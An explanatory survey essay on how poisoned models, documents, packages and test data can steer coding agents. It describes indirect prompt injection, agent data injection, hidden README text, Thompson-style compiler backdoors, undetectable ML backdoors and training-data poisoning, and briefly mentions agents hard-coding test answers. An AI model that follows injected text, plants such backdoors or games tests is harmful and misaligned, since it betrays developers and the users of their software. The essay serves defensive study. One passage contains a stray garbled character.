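# How poisoned models, documents, libraries and test data can steer the code that AI agents write

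## What a coding agent reads, and who can write it

A coding agent is a language model with software around it that lets it read files, run commands and write code over many steps. A developer describes a change in ordinary English, and the agent makes it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used such agents every day at work.

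A coding agent usually relies on a model that a company trained, software packages that strangers publish, documents that many people wrote and test data from various sources. Together these make up its information supply chain. Most contributors mean no harm, but someone who controls even a small part of the chain can poison that part, or alter it to change what a model or agent does. The resulting program may work and pass its tests but also do something its user would not want.

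### One request, step by step

When a user asks a coding agent to add a function that downloads a monthly report from a server and saves it to disk, that request is a small share of the text the model works from. The rest arrives through the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and permissions. Anthropic, an AI company, describes its product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

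Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles a context: all the text the model receives before its next output. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, a benchmark of agents at work in poisoned projects, write the first context as three texts joined end to end:

$$I_0 = P_{system} \oplus P_{sr} \oplus P_{user}$$

The maker of the agent writes the system prompt, $P_{system}$, and the developer types $P_{user}$. The middle term holds skills and rules, and it is less clear who writes those. A rule file contains standing instructions, such as build commands and coding conventions, that the agent loads automatically. Course material from the University of Virginia lists five places where Claude Code looks for rule files, from a developer's global defaults down to the single project, and Claude Code combines the files it finds. The project's own rule file is usually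 stored with the project, so a developer who copies a stranger's project also gets the stranger's instructions. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, and developers often take skills from public collections.

The agent then starts a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model outputs either a final answer or a call to a tool. If it calls a tool, the harness runs it, and the tool's response goes into the same context as the developer's request. The model then produces its next output from the enlarged context, and the process repeats until it stops.

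For the download function, the agent probably begins by searching the project for code that already fetches files, written by colleagues, past contributors and other agents. If the request refers to an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, the agent reads that too. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that a project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file, while visitors' agents read it. Anyone with an account can write issues and comments, and the maintainers' own agents read them, so a poisoned issue threatens the project, whereas a poisoned README threatens its users.

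Next the agent looks up how the server's interface works. It may open a manual, a forum answer or, for a less routine job, a research paper, and the developer may never learn which pages it opened. It also needs a package to handle the download. Such a package is a dependency, meaning outside software that a program installs and uses, and anyone can publish one on the large public registries. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) models an attacker who edits only a project's documentation, so that the agent installs a package from the wrong source, under the wrong name or in a version with a known flaw. A developer typing the same command might notice an odd name, but the agent runs the installation without pausing.

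Finally, the agent writes the function, runs the tests, reads the output and revises. Contributors wrote the test files, a third party may have supplied the sample reports, and whoever operates the server wrote its error messages. The agent cannot skip this material because it needs to read failures to repair its code. Running the tests was the most dangerous of the four tasks that Zhu and colleagues gave one agent in poisoned projects. The planted code stole a secret in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, compared with 8.6% when it was to fix a bug.

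### Four entry points

An entry point is the part of the information supply chain through which adversarial content arrives. There are four:

- The model itself. The people who can affect it are those who trained it, those whose text went into the training data and, for a downloaded model, anyone who modified it before the download.
- Dependencies, meaning packages and libraries. Skills belong here too, since a developer installs them in much the same way.
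- Documents: rule files, READMEs, issues, comments, existing code, manuals, web pages and research papers.
- Test data, which covers test files, sample inputs and benchmarks, along with the output that tests and services return.

The model differs from the other things an attacker can poison because it reads them. A poisoned model can affect every project it works on, and searching any one project's files would not reveal the cause. Dependencies also differ from the rest, because a malicious package can run its own code when it is installed, even if the model has read none of it.

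These categories can overlap. An edited README that leads an agent to a malicious package enters as a document but does its damage through a dependency. The entry point in this case is the document, because that is what the adversary had to control. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) offer a finer classification in their systematic review, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, which sorts 42 attack techniques by how the content arrives, what form it takes and how it spreads. The advantage of the coarser division is that it follows whom a developer has to trust.

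### Two readers, one page

A developer who checks the same page as the agent may still miss the adversary's text. GitHub and similar sites turn raw text into a formatted page, which people read, while most agents receive the raw text. Nakibly and Babo describe several kinds of content that appear only in the raw version, including HTML comments, invisible Unicode characters and text in the same colour as the background. GitHub strips certain styling that hides text, but package registries and documentation sites that display the same README leave it in place. Hidden text isn't necessarily hostile, and most of what their census found was projects' notes to their own agents.

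A web server can send different pages to different visitors. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a July 2026 demonstration in which Ayush Paul's site served hostile text only to software that identified itself as Claude. A developer who opened the same address in a browser would not have seen that text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Such text can do harm whether it is visible or hidden, because the model has no reliable way to treat everything it looks up as information rather than instructions. People knew this before coding agents were common.

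On 12 September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was asked to translate a sentence and instead obeyed a command inside it. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as part of a database command. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current architectures.

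In those first cases, the attacker typed directly into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead places instructions in material that a model reads during a task, so that the model follows someone other than its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea, and one of its demonstrations already involved code. Instructions in a comment inside a package changed the suggestions of the completion tool GitHub Copilot when a developer opened the package. The effect was fragile and weakened considerably inside larger applications. But Copilot at that time received only the snippets that a selection routine passed to it, whereas a present-day agent opens files on its own.

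No cure has followed because of how language models process text. A model receives one sequence of tokens (short chunks of text) and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model therefore has no inherent distinction between data and instruction, and that developers add any separation on top. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges.

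Role tags are the usual way to mark which passages in a model's context are the user's words and which are output from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening that included passages in the style of the model's private reasoning. The classifier identified these passages as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags and 83% with no tags. The故 figure was again 85% when every passage was tagged as the user's, which shows that style outweighed the tags.

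The effect carries over to behaviour. When Ye and colleagues reworded forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove its characteristic style, attack success fell from 61% to 10%. In the same study, a plain hidden command in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. But this resistance seems to rest largely on recognising familiar attacks, and a rewording or a change of setting can undo it. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put byte-identical text in different places and measured how often an agent running GPT-5.4-mini acted on it. The agent did so in 8.9% of trials when the text was in a static file, and in 93.3% when the text came back as an error message after the agent's own action.

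### Commands, falsehoods and bad examples

A model can read three different kinds of adversarial content, though people tend to call them all "prompt injection". Suppose the agent, still working on the download function, opens a page about the server. The page might contain an injected instruction, such as a command to send a copy of every report to another address. It might falsely state that the server's security certificate needs no checking. Or it might contain only a flawed sample function, which saves files under whatever name the server supplies, and the agent copies it.

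Choi and colleagues give a formal version of the first contrast. Let $I$ be the legitimate instructions, $D_T$ the data that the agent can trust (for instance the author's name that GitHub attaches to a comment), $D_U$ the data that outsiders control (the comment's text) and $D_A$ the adversary's addition to it. An instruction injection succeeds when

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx LLM(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

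so that the model responds as if the addition had been part of its instructions. In what they call agent data injection, the right-hand side is $LLM(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$: the model responds as if the addition were trusted data. The agent goes on doing the user's task with a false picture of the facts. In one of their cases an outsider's GitHub comment passed for a maintainer's, and coding agents ran the command it recommended. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and data injection in up to 50%. Those defences guard the line between instructions and data, and here nothing crosses it.

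A false claim can also mislead an agent without a forged author. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) wrote plausible technical articles around a false claim and supplied them to agents that solve security exercises. The outcome depended mostly on whether the agent could check the claim. In one exercise, the agent rejected the claim when the target's source code contradicted it. In another, the agent built its strategy on a claim about an outside component that it could not inspect. When no competing account was available, agents adopted the false claim in all 23 runs, across three model families. These agents attack practice targets rather than write ordinary software, so the rate is weak evidence about coding agents. But the dependence on checkable evidence plausibly carries over, and a coding agent may be unable to check a claim about somebody else's server.

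Insecure code in a project can lead an agent to write more of it, even without any text making a claim about that code. Sun and colleagues gave agents 20 functions to complete in real C and C++ projects, using two versions of each project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was safe. When the similar code was unsafe, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller when the task was a self-contained web application and the flawed code nearby was irrelevant to it, with a drop of 3.4 points compared with having no nearby code. Failure to recognise the flaws doesn't explain most of the copying, because the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked afterwards to review their own vulnerable code.

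Nobody had attacked those projects. Sun and colleagues leave deliberate planting out of their study, though they expect it to exploit the same mechanism. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) does study deliberate planting. Its planted examples contain a working but vulnerable function, with comments that falsely present the code as safe. A filter that searches for commands would miss these examples because they contain none.

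### Steered programs, hijacked actions and honest mistakes

An attack can produce a steered program or a hijacked action. A steered program does the requested task but also carries a flaw or behaviour that an adversary wanted. For example, the finished download function might also send each report to a stranger every month. A hijacked action is a harmful act by the agent itself, such as running a command or leaking a secret. The agent might upload the developer's passwords while writing a sound function.

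*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) concerns steered programs, in which an altered rule file leads the agent to write code that imports an attacker's package instead of the genuine one. Zhu and colleagues counted whether a secret left the machine during the session. Fu and colleagues also counted acts by the agent, so neither study's percentages estimate how often an agent writes a steered program. The distinction also matters for protection, because confining the agent to a sealed-off machine limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but a steered program leaves that machine with the developer's approval and runs elsewhere.

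Neither outcome requires an injected instruction. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run hostile code from a downloaded archive, and Willison first classified the case as prompt injection. A reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. Willison agreed and described it as an attack through the agent's environment.

Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish from attacks, since an adversary and a tired colleague can write the same flawed code. The unchecked file name in the download function would fail the same security test whoever put it there. But a colleague makes mistakes without regard to the tests, so the tests have some chance of catching them, while an adversary who knows the tests can place a flaw where none of them would detect it.

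## Theory: random errors and chosen errors

Code generation is a search among possible programs. Many programs could download a monthly report, for example, and a coding agent keeps revising its draft until a check accepts one. How much we can rely on that acceptance depends on whether the remaining flaws arose by accident or someone chose them.

### Many programs pass the same check

Suppose the check consists of $n$ tests, each an input $x_i$ with an expected output $y_i$. The agent may then hand over any program in the set

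$$A = \{\,p : p(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n\,\}$$

A program in $A$ can do anything with inputs that the tests don't cover. A function that receives a 64-bit number and answers yes or no has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{2^{64}}$ ways to answer them all. A thousand tests fix a thousand answers and leave $2^{2^{64}-1000}$ ways to answer the rest. Almost all of these are absurd, and no trained model would write them. But $A$ also contains plausible programs that a user would not want, such as the download function with the unchecked file name, which passes every test in which the sample server supplies an ordinary name.

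The computer scientist John Regehr describes a larger case in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026). A C compiler that Claude wrote passed the "torture test suite" of GCC, a long-established compiler, along with other tests. It still translated some correct programs wrongly because of 34 serious bugs that nobody had planted.

### Two models of error

In the random model, flaws occur independently of the check, as an honest colleague's mistakes do, so a test suite that catches 95% of them will catch about 95% of the next batch too. In the adversarial model, someone who knows something about the check steers the search towards a flawed program that will pass the check.

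Security engineers have drawn this contrast for decades. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts "Murphy's" computer, where things merely go wrong, with a network under an opponent's control, which may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, in which computers identify each other by exchanging perhaps two to five messages. Although such protocols are short enough to check by hand, serious flaws in two published ones went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years. In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier applies the contrast to programming in general, writing that reliable software has to withstand random faults, while secure software has to withstand an intelligent adversary who keeps trying.

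Tests filter out random errors better than errors chosen to evade them. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 1,000 programs, of which 10% have accidental flaws. Tests catch 95% of the flawed programs and reject none of the sound ones, so they accept 5 flawed programs and 900 sound ones, and 0.6% of the accepted programs are flawed. If an adversary steers 10 of the 1,000 programs towards flaws that the tests miss, all 10 pass, along with about 5 accidentally flawed programs from the other 990. About 15 of the 906 accepted programs are then flawed, or 1.7%.

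| Programs steered | Accidental flaws caught | Flawed programs accepted | All programs accepted | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 901 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 15 | 906 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 99% | 11 | 902 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 95% | 10 | 905 | 1.1% |

Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the accidental flaws that tests miss, but none of the chosen ones. It therefore cuts the flawed share by four-fifths when there is no adversary, but by only about a quarter when there is one. Even tests that caught every accidental flaw would leave the share at 1.1% with an adversary present. Halving the number of programs the adversary can reach lowers the share slightly more than raising the catch rate to 99% does.

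The example assumes an adversary who knows exactly what the tests miss. To relax that, let $a$ be the share of programs that the adversary steers, $q$ the chance that a steered program passes, $p$ the accidental flaw rate among the rest and $c$ the share of accidental flaws that the tests catch. The flawed share of accepted programs is then

$$\frac{aq + (1-a)\,p\,(1-c)}{aq + (1-a)(1-pc)}$$

An adversary who knows nothing about the tests does no better than chance, so $q = 1-c$, and better tests stop planted flaws as readily as accidental ones. With perfect knowledge of the tests, $q = 1$. Most real adversaries presumably fall between these two cases.

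Attackers can still exploit accidental flaws that pass the checks. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that using AI checkers on AI-written code leaves a long tail of security bugs, which better-resourced or more persistent adversaries can find. These adversaries have to search the finished program, while someone who planted a flaw already knows where it is.

### One edit, chosen or random

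Si and Zhang tested this contrast experimentally in programming by example, a narrow area of program synthesis. Here a system infers a program from a few input-output pairs, much as a spreadsheet guesses how to fill a column. The pairs both specify the task and are used to check the result, so an adversary who edits one changes what counts as correct. Suppose two examples turn full names into first names. If someone replaces the second output with the surname, "return the first word" and "return the second word" each fit one example, and a tie-breaking rule may pick the wrong program. A random typo in that output would hardly ever favor a particular wrong program.

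Earlier work on noisy examples mostly tried to keep the expected error low when mistakes come from some random process. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, instead look for the worst case:

$$\min_{S} \ \max_{\hat{E}\,:\,d(E^{*},\hat{E}) \le k} \ \mathrm{err}\big(S(\hat{E}),\, p^{*}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the system that infers programs, $E^{*}$ the true set of examples, $\hat{E}$ a version of $E^{*}$ with at most $k$ examples changed, and $p^{*}$ the program the user wanted. The designer picks $S$ first, and the adversary, who knows $S$, then picks the most damaging $\hat{E}$.

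On eight deliberately fragile tasks, one chosen edit produced a wrong program every time. Random typos did so in 10.3% of trials, and random replacements of the same size as the chosen edit did so in 16.7%. Si and Zhang also gave 20 fragile tasks to language models as prompts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 20 with the true examples and none after the adversary's edit. Si and Zhang built these tasks to be fragile, so the result shows that language models can be steered this way, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work.

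A task's protection depends on its margin, the number of examples on which the intended program and its nearest rival disagree. If the two programs are equally simple, an adversary has to change about half of those examples before the rival replaces the intended program. On an outside collection of tasks, a single chosen edit succeeded on only 8 of 141 (5.7%), compared with 1.0% of trials with random typos. On a public benchmark, the protection ended abruptly. With three examples per task, one edit broke 1 of 79 tasks and two edits broke all 79. With five examples, two edits broke none of 66 tasks and three broke all of them. The researchers searched a limited pool of edits, so they may have missed some that work. With more examples, the adversary needs more edits, but the user gets no gradual warning as the limit approaches.

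### Taking away the choice

Regehr would remedy bad agent code by leaving the agent as little choice as possible. He calls his goal of "zero degrees of freedom" aspirational and proposes to approach it with executable oracles, which are programs that automatically judge some aspect of the code. The simplest oracle is a single test case, but it is weak. Csmith and YARPGen, which generate endless test programs for compilers, are much stronger. Regehr argues that the 34 bugs would not have survived if the agent had used these tools in its testing loop.

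Oracles work best when they check for opposite faults. Regehr asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write small functions that a compiler uses to infer facts about a value before the program runs. Such a function can be wrong, or it can be correct but too vague to be useful. One tool verified that the functions were sound and another measured how precise they were. Codex had to satisfy both, and it produced better functions than Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's earlier work. Opposing oracles also make it harder for agents to cheat, as Regehr has seen them do by hard-coding the answers to particular tests.

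His essay is about poor workmanship, but the proposal also applies to sabotage. If every program that passes behaves identically in all the ways a user cares about, an adversary has nothing left to choose. However, Regehr lists security among the things that available oracles cannot pin down, so the freedom that is hardest to remove is much the same freedom that an adversary wants. Fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, might never detect that it misuses a cryptographic library. A download function that skips the check on the server's certificate will work with every honest server in the test suite.

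### Behaviour on rare inputs

Random testing has a further weakness when someone chooses the flaw. A program could behave correctly except on one input in $2^{64}$. If testers draw inputs at random, the chance that $n$ tests include the bad one is about $n/2^{64}$. A machine running a billion tests a second would have a 0.17% chance of finding it in a year, and would need about 585 years on average.

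An accidental flaw that rare would hardly matter, because ordinary users would never encounter it either. A planted flaw matters because the adversary knows the input that triggers it and can supply that input whenever it is useful. Testers therefore can't make the usual inference that a program that behaved well on many typical inputs will behave well in service.

The calculation applies only to checks that sample a program's behaviour. In ordinary source code, a reviewer can see a comparison with one special value and may ask what it is for. Some analysis tools can also work backwards from a branch in the code to an input that reaches it. Both methods require code that people or tools can read, and the inside of a trained model is not written in such code.

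### Several reviewers, one source

A developer who distrusts one check can add more. If three reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of flaws will get past all three. The same reasoning supports running an agent several times and keeping the answer that most runs agree on.

The assumption that errors are independent can fail even without an attacker. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it for N-version programming, in which separate people write the same program and a vote among their outputs decides the result. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Every version was right on more than 99% of them, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many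 as independent failures would have produced, because students working separately had made mistakes on the same parts of the problem.

Poisoned material adds a more direct link. Suppose that in 1% of cases all the reviewers read the same poisoned page, which leads every one of them to accept the flaw. If $s$ is that share, $m$ the chance that a single reviewer misses a flaw otherwise and $r$ the number of reviewers, then the chance that all of them miss it is

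$$s + (1-s)\,m^{r}$$

For three reviewers this comes to 1.1%, eleven times what it would be if their errors were independent. Adding a fourth reviewer lowers it only to 1.01%, and no number of reviewers can lower it below 1%. Three runs of one coding agent face the same risk if each run opens the same manual, as does a reviewing agent that loads the same rule file as the agent whose work it reviews.

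Si and Zhang's defence ran into the same limit. They split the examples into separate groups, inferred a program from each group and took a majority vote among the programs. On their constructed fragile tasks, voting restored the right program every time the adversary changed one example. On the public benchmark, each task had three groups of one example, so two edits gave the adversary a majority and accuracy fell to zero on all 79 tasks. Choosing the groups at random and keeping them secret did not help on the benchmark. The adversary had to poison two groups separately, whereas poisoning a single page is enough to reach every run that reads it.

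### Thompson's compiler

Checking can also fail because the flaw is in a tool that the checker trusts. The classic argument comes from Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and the existing version of a compiler usually compiles the next one.

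*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes Thompson's attack, which makes two changes to a compiler. The first makes the compiler insert a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain target, such as the program that handles logins. The second makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this version once and then deletes the changes from the source. Anyone who then reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but compiling the clean compiler source with the poisoned compiler produces another poisoned compiler.

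Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. David A. Wheeler published a less drastic answer in 2005. He compiled the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, used the result to compile the same source again, and compared the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the build process is deterministic and the suspect compiler is clean, the two match. The second compiler probably doesn't contain the same backdoor, so the method restores the independence that the attack removes.

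A model that writes code resembles Thompson's compiler. If a user throws away a suspicious program and asks the same poisoned model for a new one, the flaw may come back, and the model may also overlook it in review. Wheeler's comparison doesn't work well for models, because two models seldom write identical programs from one request and a difference between their programs proves nothing. Models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same public text. Roesner and Kohno use poisoned benchmarks to apply Thompson's idea to agents that rewrite their own software. They find the attack far less dependable than Thompson's, which was deterministic, because theirs depended on the model and on details of the agent that the attacker didn't control.

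### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who read the machine code of Thompson's poisoned compiler closely enough could still find the backdoor. Certain machine-learning models can contain backdoors that even a complete inspection provably cannot find, if some standard assumptions of cryptography hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's own test data, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. Spot-checks on random applications are unlikely to find this, for the reason given above about rare inputs.

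They prove two kinds of result:

- **Against someone who can only query the model.** This construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a private key can sign but anyone can verify. The altered classifier looks for a valid signature hidden in the input and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even a single input on which the altered and original classifiers differ.
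- **Against someone who sees everything, including weights and training data.** This result covers only two simple kinds of model: one that learns from random Fourier features, which are fixed random transformations of the input, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The firm runs the prescribed training on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

The proofs for full inspection use reductions, showing that any efficient method for telling a backdoored model from a clean one would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. For random Fourier features, that problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the single-layer networks, it is sparse PCA, a statistical problem whose hardness follows from that of planted clique,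 the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph. None of these proofs covers the large language models inside coding agents.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised doubts about the lattice assumption by publishing a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems asymptotically much faster than anyone had known to be possible. The quantum-computing theorist Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two widely used problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical even on a machine large enough to run it. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

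The backdoor proof for random Fourier features appears to still hold. The algorithm exploits extra algebraic structure in module lattices, and the worst-case problems behind Continuous Learning With Errors concern general lattices, which lack that structure. A panel of cryptographers reports in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and that its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for those systems. Planted clique is not a lattice problem, and the signature construction can use any secure signature scheme, lattice-based or not.

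A more important limit is who can install these backdoors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. These labels mark which inputs should set off the backdoor. The core of the proof is that a training process that installs a secret rule from $m$ labelled examples has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. If a rule is too hard for any efficient process to learn, training cannot install it.

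Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this account. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. This doesn't contradict the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker controls the random numbers used in training or builds the model directly. For a coding agent, it means that someone who only contributes poisoned text of the kind Kaneko studies cannot obtain a cryptographically hidden backdoor, but the company that trains the model, or a stranger who modifies it before download, might. The result is also little help to a developer who suspects nothing, because the defender needs a supply of inputs already labelled as triggering the backdoor.

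Defenders can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the firm used them, though this takes a lot of work and helps little when the client is also paying for the firm's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows roughly how large the adversary's changes are. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a signature-based backdoor can survive a short round of further training, which would be an easier fix.

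### Where the random model is good enough

All of this assumes that an adversary exists, which may be the weakest assumption for most programs. In the worked example, the adversary reached one program in 100. If the figure were one in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 would contain on average 5 accidental flaws that pass and 0.01 chosen ones, and a team would do better to spend its money on tests. The two kinds would be equally common if about one program in 200 were steered. How often coding agents encounter hostile text has to be measured. Better tests lower the break-even point because they let fewer accidental flaws through, so chosen flaws make up more of the remaining risk. With tests that catch 99% of accidental flaws, chosen flaws would predominate from about one steered program in 1,000.

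Many adversaries will also know too little to do what the theoretical model allows. They may not know which tests a project runs or which AI model its developers use, and the agent's search may never return the page they poison. Roesner and Kohno tried several vulnerabilities, and not all of them worked. On one of the three agents they studied, the attack worked only after they altered an internal prompt that a real attacker could not have changed.

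Anderson and Needham also point to surveys of banking systems and utility meters, which showed that the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Clever attacks on sound designs were less common. A defence that removes ordinary mistakes therefore removes many of the openings that attackers use.

The stakes of an error matter as much as its frequency. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono separate accidental risks, where an AI system makes a mistake, from malicious ones, where someone has altered it to produce harmful output. They consider it largely acceptable to use AI-written code with minimal review in personal projects, but worry about the practice spreading into professional work. For a script that renames holiday photographs, it is probably enough to treat errors as random.

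An average is less useful as a program gains users or access to money and secrets, because adversaries choose their targets as well as their flaws. In the worked example, the accidental flaws would be scattered across the 1,000 programs regardless of value, while the 10 chosen ones might all be in payment systems. Averages can also mislead when many agents read one popular page, because data from years when nobody poisons the page can't show how much damage poisoning it would do.

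## Experiments on poisoned models

Researchers have spent several years testing what it takes to poison a model, first with small code-completion models and more recently with models that run as agents.

Outside material can enter a model at several stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of public text and code. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller, selected datasets, either by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. If the developer then publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, anyone can download, alter and republish them.

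### From public pages to training data

Most text on the web never reaches a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for a comment left on a web page. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much pretraining text. Standard extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. For a page picked at random, the chance of inclusion is therefore

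$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they only simulated the posting. On live sites, moderators and spam filters would probably lower the success rate.

Training code comes mostly from public repositories. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that some collectors take only repositories with several hundred stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. But stars can be bought, and other collections set no minimum.

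*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) objects that outsiders typically cannot reach the training data and pipelines of large hosted models. That seems right for post-training data, which companies usually choose in private, but it is less convincing for pretraining, which draws heavily on the open web.

An attacker who publishes altered weights doesn't have to get past any of these filters. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that organisations don't necessarily test a downloaded model's behaviour before they deploy it. Some commercial coding tools build on models from elsewhere. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Cursor's Composer 2, which started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They do not suggest that anyone poisoned it.

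### Sound code in most settings, flawed code in one

Suppose that nearly all the download functions in the training data check the server's certificate, but those in files with one licence notice skip the check. Training rewards the model for predicting this code accurately, whether or not the code is secure, so the model does best if it learns to leave out the check in files with that notice and include it elsewhere.

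Such a hidden conditional behaviour is called a backdoor, and the condition that activates it is its trigger. Developers won't add a trigger to their own files to help an attacker, so Rubel and colleagues assume the attacker picks something already there, such as a licence text or an import statement. The choice of trigger determines whose code the attack affects. Some attacks have no separate trigger, and the flaw appears whenever the task calls for the relevant kind of code.

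Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\text{flaw} \mid \text{trigger}], \qquad \text{false triggering rate} = \Pr[\text{flaw} \mid \text{no trigger}]$$

An attacker wants a high success rate and a false triggering rate no higher than a clean model's. Ordinary benchmarks rarely contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can score well on them whatever the attack's success rate.

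In all the experiments below, the researchers poisoned the models themselves, so they knew how much poison they had used and could compare each model with a clean one. Such experiments can show that an attack can work and roughly how much poison it takes, but not whether any model now in use is poisoned.

### Early work, 2021 to 2024

The earliest experiments targeted code completion models, which suggest the next few words or lines as a developer types. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues poisoned two small ones, Pythia and GPT-2, so that they recommended an insecure mode of encryption, in some versions only to chosen groups of developers. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, could spot the flawed code in the training files. Aghakhani and colleagues later hid the flawed code in comments, which those tools generally ignore. The model's suggestions still contained the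 undisguised flaw, so a developer who scanned them could catch it.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented CodeBreaker, an attack that uses GPT-4 to disguise flawed code without changing what it does. Five static analysis tools failed to flag the disguised code, as did GPT-4 acting as a reviewer. An attacker plants this code in repositories that a victim might collect for fine-tuning, and the poisoned model produces it when the trigger appears. Newer models such as GPT-5 now identify some of the code that got past GPT-4.

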